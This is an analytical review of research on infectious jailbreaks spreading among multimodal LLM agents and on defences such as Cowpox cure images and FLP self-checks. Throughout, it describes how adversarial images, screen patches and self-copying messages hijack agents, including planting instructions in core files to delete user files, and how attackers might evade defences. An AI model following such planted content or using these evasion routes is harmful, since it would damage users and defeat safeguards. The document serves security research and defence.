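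The main result holds despite these problems because the effect is so large. All eight defended runs recovered, and no undefended run did. The 94% figure for the undefended 6-pixel border comes from one of the duplicated rows, but leaving it out would hardly change the comparison, since the other two undefended runs were at 97% and 99% in round 50. However, differences of a few points between rows mean little, and the round 16 figures are too unreliable to show how much the defence slowed the early spread.

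### A slower virus than in *Agent Smith*

The undefended outbreaks were also slower than those in *Agent Smith*. With the 6-pixel border and role-play instructions, Gu and colleagues found that 89% of 256 agents had been infected at least once by round 16. Wu and colleagues report 44% for 128 agents. Even if the correct figure is 61% or a little more, it is well below what the smaller population should have reached. The other attacks also spread more slowly. With the fainter pixel attack, Gu and colleagues report 89%, and Wu and colleagues report 37%.

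Chance may explain part of this, since a single run that starts from one copy can be delayed by several rounds at the beginning. The virus images may also have been weaker. A slow start or a weaker virus would make the task easier if it gave the cure more time to catch up. Ma and colleagues later reran Cowpox and often found cumulative infection close to 100%.

### More defenders and larger populations

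Wu and colleagues varied the number of defenders from 1 to 16. With more defenders, one of them meets the virus sooner, and the outbreak peaks earlier and lower. The peak fell from 100% with no defenders to about 40% with 16.

A peak of 40% is still high when sixteen agents, an eighth of the population, are defenders. By the same estimate as before, the virus would have infected only about 6% of agents, or seven or eight, before it reached a defender. The outbreak then grew several times larger because the cure again started from one copy and had to catch up with the virus.

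When the population grew from 128 to 256 and then 512 agents with four defenders, the peak came later and was higher. The share of agents that escaped infection seemed to decline, although their number rose. This follows from the estimate, because the cure still starts from one agent while a fifth of 512 is about 102, so the gap it has to close is four times as large as it is among 128.

Wu and colleagues tested no system larger than 512 agents, though they have systems of up to millions in mind. With only a handful of defenders in a population of a million, almost every agent would probably be infected before the cure became common. Making a fixed percentage of agents defenders should work much better, but would require more defenders as the population grew.

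### Albums, histories and the size of the first attack

In tests with albums of 5, 7, 10 and 15 pictures, smaller albums meant fewer agents were infected at the peak, but more were infected at some point during the run. Wu and colleagues attribute both effects to agents losing the two images sooner.

As the history grew from three exchanges to five and then seven, infection peaked lower and ended closer to zero. An agent that keeps the harmful text in its history for longer also spreads the cure for longer. The result supports the suspicion that a short history weakens the cure late in an outbreak. It also means that the proof's assumption of an infinitely long history favours the defence.

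When Wu and colleagues raised the number of agents given the virus image at the start from 1 to 16, the outbreak came earlier but its peak hardly changed. With four defenders, a virus that starts in one agent usually spreads to more than 16 before a defender meets it, so starting with 16 infected agents is much like starting with one some rounds earlier. Wu and colleagues expect a much larger initial attack to raise the peak.

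### Ten viruses and mixed models

In another test, randomly chosen agents started with ten different virus images. This could make the defence harder, because a cure that outscores one virus image might not outscore the others. Wu and colleagues publish the curves but give no numbers or conclusion.

This test also used a different retrieval rule. The module chose among the three best matches with different probabilities, instead of always returning the best one. A virus image in second place can therefore still be retrieved when a cure scores highest, and a virus image that scores highest is sometimes passed over. Because both the number of viruses and the retrieval rule changed, the test can't separate their effects.

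In the mixed population, each agent received a random choice of multimodal model (LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP) and retrieval encoder (CLIP or DINO v2). The virus spread less well than in a uniform population, but the cure worked almost as well. Wu and colleagues explain that the cure only has to suit the retrieval encoders, whereas the virus image also has to control the multimodal models. This is the best experimental support for their view that a cure is easier to make than a virus, though again they give no figures. They also don't explain how DINO v2, which works on images alone, matched pictures with written plans.

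### Why a weak detector was enough

Each defender used LLaVA itself as its inspector, asking it to say yes or no to whether an answer was harmful. Wu and colleagues tested the inspector on a mix of ordinary chats between agents and harmful outputs from AdvBench, the collection from which Gu and colleagues took their target sentences. It judged 84.7% of the items correctly in one pass, and 89.1% when it had three passes and a single "yes" was enough to flag an item.

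| | Correct | False alarms | Missed harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 84.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Three passes | 89.1% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the errors are evidently shares of all the items tested, although Wu and colleagues label them false positive and false negative rates. The true rates must be higher. If half the items were harmful (the actual proportion is not stated), the inspector missed 25% of the harmful ones in one pass and 6% in three passes.

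Even a miss rate of 25% would delay the defender little if the misses were random, because a defender would recognise the virus after 1.33 meetings on average. The three-pass result suggests that the misses are not entirely random. If half the items were harmful, the three passes missed 6% of the harmful outputs, whereas independent passes would have missed under 2%. An attack that used a sentence the inspector often fails to recognise could therefore spread for much longer.

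False alarms are few but not negligible. Four defenders together answer about 128 questions in 64 rounds. On the same assumption about the mix, a single-pass inspector would wrongly flag about seven of those answers in a healthy population. Each time, the defender would needlessly release an unusually attractive picture.

### Were the agents still useful?

Wu and colleagues checked this by giving every agent a request from LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, in each of 128 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the replies. In a healthy population, adding Cowpox made almost no difference to the average score, so false alarms did no visible damage. During an attack the score dropped sharply, and with Cowpox it eventually recovered.

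The test measures whether agents can still answer a question well, not whether they still talk about different things, so a population that kept returning to one fishbowl could score as highly as a varied one. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the agents saw the benchmark's own pictures or ones from their albums, so the drop could come from the virus image or from the harmful text in the agents' histories.

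Wu and colleagues also tested whether a cure made from the virus image restores what the picture originally showed. They made 200 virus images, turned each into a cure, and compared agents' answers about the virus and the cure with their answers about the unaltered picture. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording, answers about the virus images scored about 0.01 and answers about the cures scored between 0.82 and 0.87. The cures were thus harmless, and agents described them in almost the same words as the originals.

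### A virus made from the cure

An attacker who controls an agent can also receive the cure and study it. To test this, Wu and colleagues used a cure image to compute a new virus image meant to outscore it, then released the new virus in round 65. This caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak than the first.

The researchers conclude that some agents were immune to the new virus. But the new image may simply have been weaker, because it had to beat a high-scoring cure and still control the model. Releasing the same image into a population that had never been exposed to a cure would show which explanation is right, but they don't report doing this. The first outbreak was largely over by the time the new image was released, so if the agents were immune, their protection must have lasted for some time, which is also encouraging.

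One test of this kind is weak evidence that a defence will hold. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, even though the people who proposed them had tried attacks designed to defeat them. Those defences had appeared at leading machine learning conferences, including ICML, where Wu and colleagues presented Cowpox. The attack on Cowpox also targeted only the cure's advantage in retrieval and not the inspector, although the defence depends on both.

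### Is there a cure for every virus?

Wu and colleagues claim that for any virus image there is a cure with a retrieval score at least as high. They argue that both sides want a picture that matches the plans of infected agents, but the attacker's picture must also make the model write the harmful text. The attacker therefore chooses from only some of the pictures available to the defender, so the attacker's best picture can't score higher than the defender's best.

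The reasoning is sound if both sides may alter the same starting picture by the same amount, but it proves less than a defender needs. The claim as worded doesn't require the cure to be harmless, so the virus image itself counts as a cure. If the cure must be harmless, the defender also has a constraint, and the attacker's options are no longer a subset of the defender's. The evidence that this constraint weakens the cure only slightly comes from experiments with the 200 recovered pictures and the mixed population.

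A score "at least as high" also allows a tie, which is not enough to displace the virus. Suppose, hypothetically, that the highest score any picture can reach on infected agents' plans is 0.40. A cure could outscore a virus image that scores 0.35, but not one that scores 0.40. The attacker's extra constraint makes 0.40 harder to reach but does not rule it out.

The room for a cure to beat an adversarial picture probably varies between systems. In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an altered picture had a huge lead over unaltered ones, but the lead shrank to a factor of 1.9 when they used a collection of bird photographs and a different encoder. Those comparisons were against ordinary pictures, whereas a cure has to beat a picture that someone has already optimized.

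Even if a cure exists, the defender may not find it in time. A computer that adjusts pixels step by step can get stuck before it reaches the best picture. When Wu and colleagues start from a harmless picture, they keep adjusting it until it scores at least as high as the virus image, with no limit on the number of steps. The defender starts only once the outbreak is under way, after the attacker may have spent days preparing the virus image.

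The simulations leave out this delay, because the defender makes the cure in the same chat round that it detects the virus. In a real system, the agents would keep chatting while the cure was being computed. An ideal virus multiplies about 1.5-fold per round early on, so if the computation took five rounds, the number of infected agents would grow more than sevenfold before the first cure appeared.

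### Repetition, lost pictures and a single test environment

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents tend to settle on one or two cure images, which makes the conversations monotonous. They suggest temporarily switching off retrieval and having the defenders send out cures based on varied pictures, but they don't test this. Switching off retrieval for the other agents as well would require some control over how those agents retrieve pictures.

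Wu and colleagues also concede that the cure can't fully restore information lost during an outbreak. They describe the recovery of one agent, Mary, whose album held ten different pictures before the infection. When the cure arrived, the album held six different pictures, including the virus image, because the virus and a snowman each appeared three times. Some of this narrowing would happen without an attack, since popular pictures multiply in any population of this kind. But the cure doesn't bring back the missing pictures, and the only remedy Wu and colleagues offer is for the defenders to keep copies of pictures they see in ordinary chats.

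The researchers tested Cowpox only in the environment built for *Agent Smith*, and they expect both the attack and the defence to need changes elsewhere. They argue that the cure should work in most systems where the virus does, because both spread in the same way. That is plausible for the spreading itself, but unlike the virus, the defence also needs an inspector that recognises the harm and agents that chat slowly enough for a defender to compute a cure.

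## Can agents find and delete the image themselves?

Cowpox leaves the virus image in circulation and relies on a more attractive picture to displace it. Ma and colleagues think a defence should remove the image instead. In their method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), each agent simulates a few chats with itself before every round. If the same picture keeps coming up, the agent searches its album for the virus image and deletes it. In their main simulations, at most 5.47% of agents ever produced the harmful text. But nearly every agent has to run the check, including those where the attack starts.

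### Does a cure leave everyone talking about one picture?

The objection to Cowpox is based on entropy, a measure of how varied a set of choices is. To calculate entropy, each picture's share of the choices is multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share, and the results are added up and the minus sign dropped. Entropy is 0 if every agent retrieves the same picture and ln 100, or about 4.6, if the agents spread evenly over 100 pictures.

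Ma and colleagues divide the population into clean, infected and cured agents. The population's entropy is at most the average entropy within the three groups, weighted by their sizes, plus the entropy of the split between them. When the cure takes over, nearly all agents are cured, so the split adds almost nothing and the limit is close to the entropy among cured agents. Ma and colleagues take this to be about zero, because cured agents all retrieve the cure.

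Suppose 90% of agents retrieve the same cure image and the other 10% are spread evenly over 100 pictures. The 90/10 split contributes 0.33 to the entropy of the retrieved images, and the variety among the 10% contributes 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, for a total of 0.79. A population split evenly between two pictures would have an entropy of 0.69, so this one is only slightly more varied.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the cure stays dominant and is a single image. The first assumption is doubtful because the cure has its advantage mainly while agents' histories contain harmful text. Wu and colleagues concede that their agents settle on one or two cures, but they suggest releasing varied ones, which could make the second assumption false. Ten equally common cures would raise the entropy to 2.3, but they might not stay equally common. Cures compete with one another as well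 as with the virus, and one that scored slightly higher would tend to displace the rest, so the defenders would probably have to keep supplying new ones.

Ma and colleagues also reran Cowpox and measured the variety of what agents retrieved. Summed over 64 rounds, retrieval entropy was 41–60% of a healthy population's with Cowpox and 27–29% with no defence. These totals include both the outbreak and its aftermath. If healthy entropy stays roughly constant, the totals at rounds 32 and 64 imply that the Cowpox populations had 30–63% of normal entropy in the second half of the run. That is a serious loss, but not the near-zero level in the argument. In two of the eight attack settings, variety was recovering.

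The agents' chats lost less variety than their choice of pictures did. A measure of how widely the chats in a round differ in meaning averaged 0.47–0.58 in Cowpox populations, 0.51 in the healthy population and 0.21–0.27 in undefended ones. Cured agents therefore return to the same few pictures but still say different things about them. The chats changed in subject more than in variety, as their average content moved further from the healthy population's than it did with FLP.

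### How an agent examines itself

FLP uses the fact that a good virus image wins whatever the agent plans to discuss. The check has four steps:

1. The agent takes on several invented characters, four by default, and groups them into pairs of questioner and answerer.
2. Each pair holds a chat in the usual way. The pictures come from the agent's own album, and nothing goes to other agents.
3. The agent calculates the entropy of the retrieved pictures and how much the chats differ in meaning.
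4. If both values are below thresholds taken from healthy populations, the agent treats itself as infected.

The check needs agents with different characters. It caught 95% of infected agents when Ma and colleagues varied the characters, but only 23% when the characters were identical. Identical characters also caused more false alarms, presumably because agents that share a character tend to choose the same picture even when the album is uninfected.

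The table gives invented results for an agent with eight characters, which make four pairs.

| Album | Pictures retrieved | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | cushion, piano, toaster, terrarium | 1.39 |
| Healthy, with a popular picture | cushion, cushion, piano, toaster | 1.04 |
| Infected, virus image fails once | virus, virus, virus, piano | 0.56 |
| Infected | virus, virus, virus, virus | 0 |

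The default of four characters gives only two pairs. Under the published formula, entropy can then be only 0, if both pairs retrieve the same picture, or 0.69, if they don't.

This test will sometimes flag healthy agents. If an agent chose at random from ten pictures, two pairs would pick the same one 10% of the time. That is close to the 12.3% of healthy agents that Ma and colleagues found were wrongly flagged by entropy alone. With a third pair, the chance that all three agreed would fall to 1%.

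The comparison of meanings therefore accounts for much of the detection. Alone, it caught 91% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 7.5% of healthy ones. Ma and colleagues report 95% and 6.8% for the two signals together. With the same agents and thresholds, a rule that requires both signals can't catch more infected agents than either signal does alone, so either the thresholds or the rehearsals must have differed.

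### Finding the culprit

An agent that judges itself infected still has to identify the picture responsible. It first compares its rehearsals with those from the previous round. If their content has changed sharply, the virus image has probably just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest picture and its newest chat record.

If the content has barely changed, the image may be anywhere in the album, so the agent splits the album in half and rehearses with each half separately. It keeps any half that passes the check and splits any half that fails. Once a failing group has three pictures or fewer, the agent deletes the whole group.

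Suppose the virus image is fourth in an album of ten. The first five pictures fail the check and the last five pass. The agent splits the first five into a group of two and a group of three. The group of three contains the virus image and fails, so the agent deletes all three pictures, including two harmless ones.

Small groups also make false alarms more likely, because two random choices agree 20% of the time among five pictures and 33% among three. In a test with 1,000 agents, FLP removed 97.7% of the virus images but also 19.4% of the harmless pictures. If the albums held the usual ten pictures, the agents deleted about three harmless pictures for every two copies of the virus. A simpler rule, deleting the newer half of the album, removed only 51.7% of the virus images.

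### Why deletion stops the spread

FLP raises γ, the chance that a carrier loses the virus image in a given round. Without a defence, γ is about 0.05 for an album of ten. Across eight versions of the attack, the check recognised between 88% and 100% of infected agents. If it recognises 88% and the agent then removes the image 97.7% of the time, γ is about 0.86. This meets the condition β ≤ 2γ even for a virus image that agents always retrieve (β = 1), which requires a γ of at least 0.5.

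The timing also helps. Agents run the check before they chat, so a new copy of the image must survive at least one check before it can spread. If misses are independent, each copy would produce only about 0.08 further copies on average, far below the average of one needed to sustain an outbreak.

In the same tests, between 5.7% and 7.1% of healthy agents flagged themselves. At that rate, a healthy agent would delete something about four times in 64 rounds. When infection is rare, most alarms would be false. With four infected agents among 128, about eight healthy agents would raise an alarm in the first round. Ma and colleagues write that 70% of the agents in these tests carried the virus. But they also report that about 86% of alarms were correct, which fits only if about 30% of agents were infected, so they may have swapped the infected and healthy shares. A swap wouldn't change the detection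 and false alarm rates.

### What happened in the simulations

The main experiments ran for 64 rounds with 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, four of which started with the virus image. Without a defence, between 47% and 55% of agents produced the harmful text in round 8. The round-by-round rule predicts 51% for an ideal image, so FLP was tested against a faster virus than the one in Wu and colleagues' own tests of Cowpox.

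In the worst of the eight runs with FLP, seven agents produced the text at some point, and no more than four did so in any one round. In five runs, no agent produced it. With Cowpox, nearly every agent produced it at some point in most of the runs. Ma and colleagues don't state how many agents ran Cowpox, although Wu and colleagues had found that this number strongly affects the peak.

Five runs were perfect because the four seeded agents also ran the check and deleted the image before the first chat. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, all four succeed about 66% of the time, close to the five runs in eight that Ma and colleagues observed. These runs show that agents can remove an infection before it spreads, but they don't test whether FLP can stop an outbreak.

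A test in which more agents started with the image, 32 of 128, is better evidence. Infection rose briefly and returned to zero within two or three rounds. Removing the image late in an outbreak would still be harder, because after many rounds an agent's album may contain only copies of it. FLP could delete the copies but could not restore the lost pictures.

### When the attacker controls an agent

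If the attacker can only add an image to an agent's album, the agent can still find and delete it. But an attacker who hosts the agent could turn off its check for such images.

The other agents would then keep receiving the virus image. An agent that receives it writes the harmful answer immediately, before the image enters its album, and FLP looks only at the album. Suppose the attacker hosts four of the 128 agents and the image always works. In each round, an ordinary agent has about a 1.6% chance of answering one of them. Over 64 rounds, about 64% of ordinary agents would produce the harmful text at least once, even if every one of them deleted the image straight afterwards. With one hosted agent the figure would be about 22%. (Ma and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.)

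FLP would still be valuable here because few agents would be infected at any one time, and the attacker would again have to reach victims one by one. But the very low cumulative infection figures depend on the first infected agents cooperating with the defence.

### Results on other models

Ma and colleagues repeated one attack on three other open models: InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. The table gives the results as percentages. "Variety kept" is retrieval entropy over the whole run, relative to that of a healthy population.

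| Model | Ever infected: no defence | Ever infected: Cowpox | Ever infected: FLP | Variety kept: no defence | Variety kept: Cowpox | Variety kept: FLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 27 | 42 | 100 |
| InternVL2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 54 |
| InstructBLIP | 100 | 100 | 0 | 64 | 61 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 96 |

FLP prevented infection on every model in the table, but all the infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical, including the peaks and the values in individual rounds. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical outbreaks, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and the evidence covers one fewer model than the table lists. The diversity results contain a similar duplicate, for borders 6 and 12 pixels wide.

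The results on InternVL2 also count against the claim that deletion preserves variety. No agent was infected, yet the population kept only 54% of its variety over the whole run, down from 73% at the halfway point. By the same estimate as before, variety in the second half was about 36% of normal, which is in the range of Cowpox's results on LLaVA. Ma and colleagues don't explain the drop. Their proof that variety returns to normal assumes that agents that delete the virus are the same as agents that never had it. Repeated false alarms could break this assumption by emptying agents' albums of harmless pictures.

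The perfect scores also call for some caution, because Ma and colleagues seem to have capped higher values at 100%. A healthy population's variety fluctuates, so a defended population's should sometimes be slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. On LLaVA, however, the published figure is exactly 100% at every round listed.

### Every agent or only a few?

Cowpox and FLP solve different problems. Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox for a defender who controls about 3% of the agents and can't change the others. Each agent has to run FLP on its own album, though FLP doesn't require the models' weights.

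The album calculation suggests roughly how many agents would need to run FLP. With albums of ten and perfect retrieval, each copy of the virus image makes ten more before it drops out. If a share f of agents run FLP and almost always delete the image, about 10 × (1 − f) of those copies reach agents that can still spread it. Bringing that number down to one requires f to be about 90%. If only 3% of agents ran FLP, the share used in Cowpox, the virus would spread almost as if there were no defence. Ma and colleagues describe FLP as running on every agent and report no test of partial coverage.

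Checking also takes more computation. A real chat requires three pieces of generated text for two agents, while two rehearsals require six for one agent. Checking would therefore require about four times as much text per agent as chatting, not counting any search of the album. Using six characters instead of four would catch over 99% of infected agents instead of 91%, but the check would take about 50% longer. Ma and colleagues suggest running it while agents are idle. Cowpox needs only a yes-or-no inspection by a few agents, plus the computation of a cure when one of them finds the virus.

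A cure image and FLP could interfere with each other if used together. An agent that keeps retrieving a cure image fails FLP's retrieval test just as an infected one does. It would then delete the cure unless its characters said varied things about the picture.

### Could an attacker avoid the check?

Ma and colleagues argue that evading the check would be difficult. A virus image works by producing the same behaviour in every conversation, and FLP looks for that sameness, so an attacker who made the behaviour more varied would weaken the attack. They didn't test this with an image designed to evade the check.

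The argument is convincing for an image that always triggers one fixed sentence, but weaker in general because FLP requires both signals. An image could dominate retrieval and still escape detection if the chats about it stayed varied, and the cure images in the Cowpox rerun come close to doing this. It is unclear whether such an image could also cause harm often enough to be useful to an attacker.

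An image could also be one that agents retrieve for only a quarter of their plans, so both rehearsals would return it just one time in 16. If an agent deleted the image only when both returned it, the album calculation suggests each copy would still make about 1.3 more. The image could therefore spread, though far more slowly than a perfect one in an undefended population. More rehearsals wouldn't necessarily help if the agent deleted the image only when all of them returned it. The agent would need to notice that one picture came up unusually often.

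### Other ways to clean up

Several other groups have proposed defences since Cowpox, mostly for agents that exchange text. Nobody appears to have tested these defences on a virus image, but their methods could help address some of FLP's weaknesses.

An agent can also make a suspect memory less likely to be retrieved without deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give every memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its retrieval score by that weight. The agent adds a little random noise to each memory's vector, looks for memories that respond abnormally and gradually lowers their weights. Useful memories can regain weight, so the effect of a false alarm need not be permanent. In the toaster example, the altered picture scored 0.80 and the cushion 0.60, so any weight below 0.75 on the altered picture would give the cushion the higher score. This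 lowers β, whereas deletion raises γ.

Other defences monitor the whole system. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to tell the original attackers from the agents they have infected, then replaces the attackers and corrects the infected agents' replies. Dealing with only the attackers left the infected agents spreading the harm. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful content back to where it entered, cleans the source and reruns the exchanges that followed. For agents arranged in a chain, this cut the success rate of attacks through poisoned memories from 29.3% to 6.7%. A system-wide monitor could deal with a hosted agent that refuses to check itself, but it needs access to every agent's messages, which nobody has in Cowpox's setting.

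A third option is to act before the agent reads or stores anything. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of an incoming message and rewrites it if it looks risky. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) changes which agents can talk to each other. Under FLP, an agent answers first and examines its album later, and checking images on arrival would close that gap.

Memories are easier to check when they are text. In a test from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a general-purpose classifier flagged all 104 infected lists of memories and none of 104 clean ones. It also flagged all 24 lists that the researchers had added legitimate instructions to. When they asked it whether the instructions came from someone other than the user, it flagged only four. A virus image contains no such instruction to read, so FLP has to infer infection from behaviour.

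The same work points out that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because infected documents still in circulation can infect it again. Similarly, in a population of chatting agents, deleting the image from one agent's album doesn't protect that agent against the next copy.

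## Would this work on today's models and agent systems?

The 2024 attack would probably fail against agents that run on closed commercial models, because an image optimized against one model rarely works on another. It could still succeed in a population that shares an open model. Self-copying text is a more immediate concern because it requires no access to a model's weights, and researchers have recently made it spread between agents running on commercial models.

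The simulations assumed that the attacker knows the models' weights, the agents share one or two models, any agent can meet any other, pictures travel unaltered, agents search their albums by similarity, and nothing inspects the pictures on the way. Some of these assumptions are much closer to current practice than others.

### Does an image work on other models?

An image optimized to jailbreak one set of models usually doesn't work on others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open multimodal models. They optimized images to make a model comply with harmful requests, first against one model at a time and then against groups of eight. Each image worked on every model they had optimized it against but had little or no effect on the rest, even when two models shared an image encoder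 or a language model.

The exceptions were models closely related to the attacked one. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for how harmful and useful they were, and the attacked model reached about 87.5%. On three other models with the same starting weights but extra training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On a version of the attacked model trained three times as long, the score was about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack. A company that keeps training its model might therefore disable an attacker's image without knowing it exists.

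An attacker with access to many models closely related to the target can do better. Images optimized against eight such models scored close to the maximum on a ninth, unless the ninth was trained in two stages instead of one.

Attacks on agents that operate a computer show the same limit. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) optimized one image against three models from the Llama 3.2 family. The image hijacked agents running on each of the three at least 92% of the time, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family.

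*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images made with its method, UltraBreak, do carry over to other models. It attributes the earlier failures to the usual training objective, which fits an image too closely to the model used to make it. UltraBreak restricts the alterations to the image and gives weight to the meaning of the target text. This emphasis on meaning may suit an attacker who wants abusive output better than one who wants a working command, since a command usually has to be exact.

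None of these results covers the closed models that most commercial agents use. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models and say that transferable attacks may exist. Still, if an image rarely works on a second open model, there is little reason to expect it to work on a closed one. There is more evidence that text jailbreaks transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which text jailbreaks computed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though they note that a later study questioned how well such attacks transfer.

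A closed model gives less protection at the retrieval step. If agents run on a commercial model but search their pictures with a public encoder such as CLIP, the attacker can still optimize an image to win the search. The image would then spread without producing any harmful text, much as it did in the failed runs of *Agent Smith*. It would crowd out other pictures, but it would become dangerous only if someone moved the agents to a model that it could control. (Nobody appears to have tested this combination.)

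### Populations with several models

Using a mix of models gives a population little protection if the attacker has the weights of all of them. Gu and colleagues infected a population split between two models. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many adjustments to the image as jailbreaking a single model. Aichberger and colleagues also succeeded against three models, but needed about 74,000 adjustments, compared with 20,000 for one model in the same setting.

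Suppose instead that the attacker can target only some of the agents. The album calculation gives a rough answer, which none of these papers works out. With albums of ten, an agent whose encoder always favours the virus image makes ten further copies before the image drops out. To every other agent the virus image is an ordinary picture, and an ordinary picture makes one copy of itself on average. If 10% of agents use the targeted encoder, the average is

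0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 copies.

This average is above the threshold of one, so the image would still spread, though slowly. Agents that ignore the attack don't stop it, because they keep passing the image on as they would any other. Only agents that delete or reject the image lower the average.

Running the agents on different multimodal models would limit the harm more than the spread, because an agent carrying the image would still pass it on even if its model resisted it.

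### When agents can't all meet

Random pairing makes the spread exponential. If the agents were arranged in a line and talked only to their neighbours, the image could advance by at most one agent per round in each direction. Reaching a million agents would take at least 500,000 rounds instead of about 40. In a star, where every chat involves one central agent, at most one new agent could become a carrier per round, which is no faster than jailbreaking agents one at a time.

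*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such arrangements using text. Each agent ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and had its own memory of statements, which it searched by similarity when another agent asked it a question. One attacker tried to make the whole town of agents believe a false claim, such as one about which restaurant served the best food.

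An ordinary attack makes the false statement easy to retrieve. Men and colleagues added a second string of optimized text that makes the model repeat the whole statement in its answer, so the next agent stores a copy that is just as easy to retrieve. The table gives the peak percentage of attacker-chosen wrong answers over 150 rounds. Each figure is an average over three populations, in which 1%, 50% or 99% of agents knew the right answers at the start.

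| Who can talk | Agents | No attacker | Ordinary attack | Self-copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 17 | 69 | 91 |
| Neighbours in a line | 20 | 13 | 21 | 44 |
| Centre and edge of a star | 20 | 14 | 20 | 39 |
| Everyone | 100 | 13 | 32 | 85 |

The figures without an attacker are not zero, presumably because agents that don't know the answer guess.

Self-copying matters most in the large population. When the number of agents grew from 20 to 100, the share of answers the ordinary attack reached fell from 69% to 32%, while the self-copying attack's share fell only from 91% to 85%. But neither attack reached half of the answers when the agents were connected in a line or a star. Restricting who could talk to whom reduced the self-copying attack more than enlarging the population did.

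The study also shows that an infectious jailbreak doesn't need an image, at least on a small open model with a similarity search. Men and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such a search, and they didn't test it on agents that review their own memories or use a safety filter.

### Exact copies and loose copies

Without the second string, the false statement lost its advantage within about three retellings because each agent rephrased it. Men and colleagues call this "toxicity disappearing". An image in *Agent Smith* avoids this problem because the software copies the file, so the model never has to reproduce it. This is the main advantage of an image over text, and it depends on systems passing along the original file.

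Many agents that use a computer take screenshots instead of exchanging files, so whatever is on the screen becomes the model's input. Aichberger and colleagues showed that an altered picture in a desktop background or a social media post can take control of such an agent. The altered area, which they call a malicious image patch, covered about a seventh of the screen.

The tests used two harmful commands, one that overloads the computer and one that opens a pornographic website. An attack counted as a success only if the agent's model wrote the whole command exactly, which took 33 tokens for one and 52 for the other. A patch optimized for a single screen failed on every other screen. Patches optimized for many screens and requests worked on new ones every time when the model always output its most probable token, and 75–90% of the time when its tokens were sampled more randomly. Success ranged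 from 24% to 98% when a different program labelled the parts of the screen.

These results show that, with enough optimization, an image can make a model write a long command without an error. This answers one doubt about infectious images, that the commands they produce would often be only almost correct.

In a more realistic test, the agent first had to open a browser and find the site, where the post with the patch was always at the top of the feed. On screens the attacker hadn't prepared for, the patch worked 38–67% of the time, depending on the command and on how randomly the model chose its words.

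If the command told the agent to share the post, other agents could come across the picture and share it too. Aichberger and colleagues describe this as a computer worm and call their work the first demonstration of its potential, but their experiments didn't test whether the attack spreads beyond the first agent.

Suppose 100 agents see each shared post, 5% of them run a model that the attacker has targeted, and the patch works on 45% of those (these numbers are again illustrative, not from the paper). Each hijacked agent then hijacks 100 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25 more on average, and the image spreads. If only 2% run a targeted model, the average falls to 0.9 and the image dies out. A public feed can therefore replace both the album and the random pairing, but the attack still depends on how many agents share a model whose weights the attacker has.

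It is less clear whether the picture would still work after being passed from agent to agent. A share button normally leaves the platform's stored copy unchanged, but an agent that posted a screenshot instead would resize and recompress the picture each time. Aichberger and colleagues allowed for resizing when they made the patches. They list random cropping, recompression and blurring as possible defences, but tested none of them and note that they might also make agents read the screen less accurately. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that an attacker can prepare for ordinary resizing and compression.

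### Agents that keep files instead of albums

Many current agents keep their memories in text files. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether ideas can spread between such agents. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on.

Their agents resembled those of OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Each had a memory file and a file named SOUL.md, which held its core instructions. The software inserted SOUL.md into the model's prompt in every session. The agents met in pairs, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then kept only their files. An infected agent then met a new partner, and the process repeated along a chain.

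The researchers created the messages without using the models' weights. A language model wrote candidates, and a program tested how well each one spread, kept the best and had the language model revise them. This process produced messages for four actions, ranging from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the user's files. The messages for all four actions spread along the chain on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed roughly constant after a small early drop.

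The message spread much more often when agents stored it in the core file. About 88% of infected agents did so, and they infected their next partner 55% of the time. The other 12% put it in an ordinary file and infected only 17% of partners, mostly because they never brought the subject up. The model reads the core file in every session, so a message stored there works like an image that is always retrieved from an album, except that the attacker doesn't need to beat a similarity search.

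Together, these rates mean that an infected agent passes the message on in about half of its meetings. *Mind Viruses* gives the rule that a message tends to spread if agents meet more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting, and here 1/p is about two.

Memory stored in text files would do little to help an adversarial image spread. A text file can hold a description of the image or a link to it, but a description loses the altered pixels, and a link works only if the agent later opens it.

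Loose copying was a problem for these messages too, and the content often drifted when the researchers tried to spread beliefs instead of actions. One message began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux. The messages that kept their content included an instruction to copy at least part of the text word for word.

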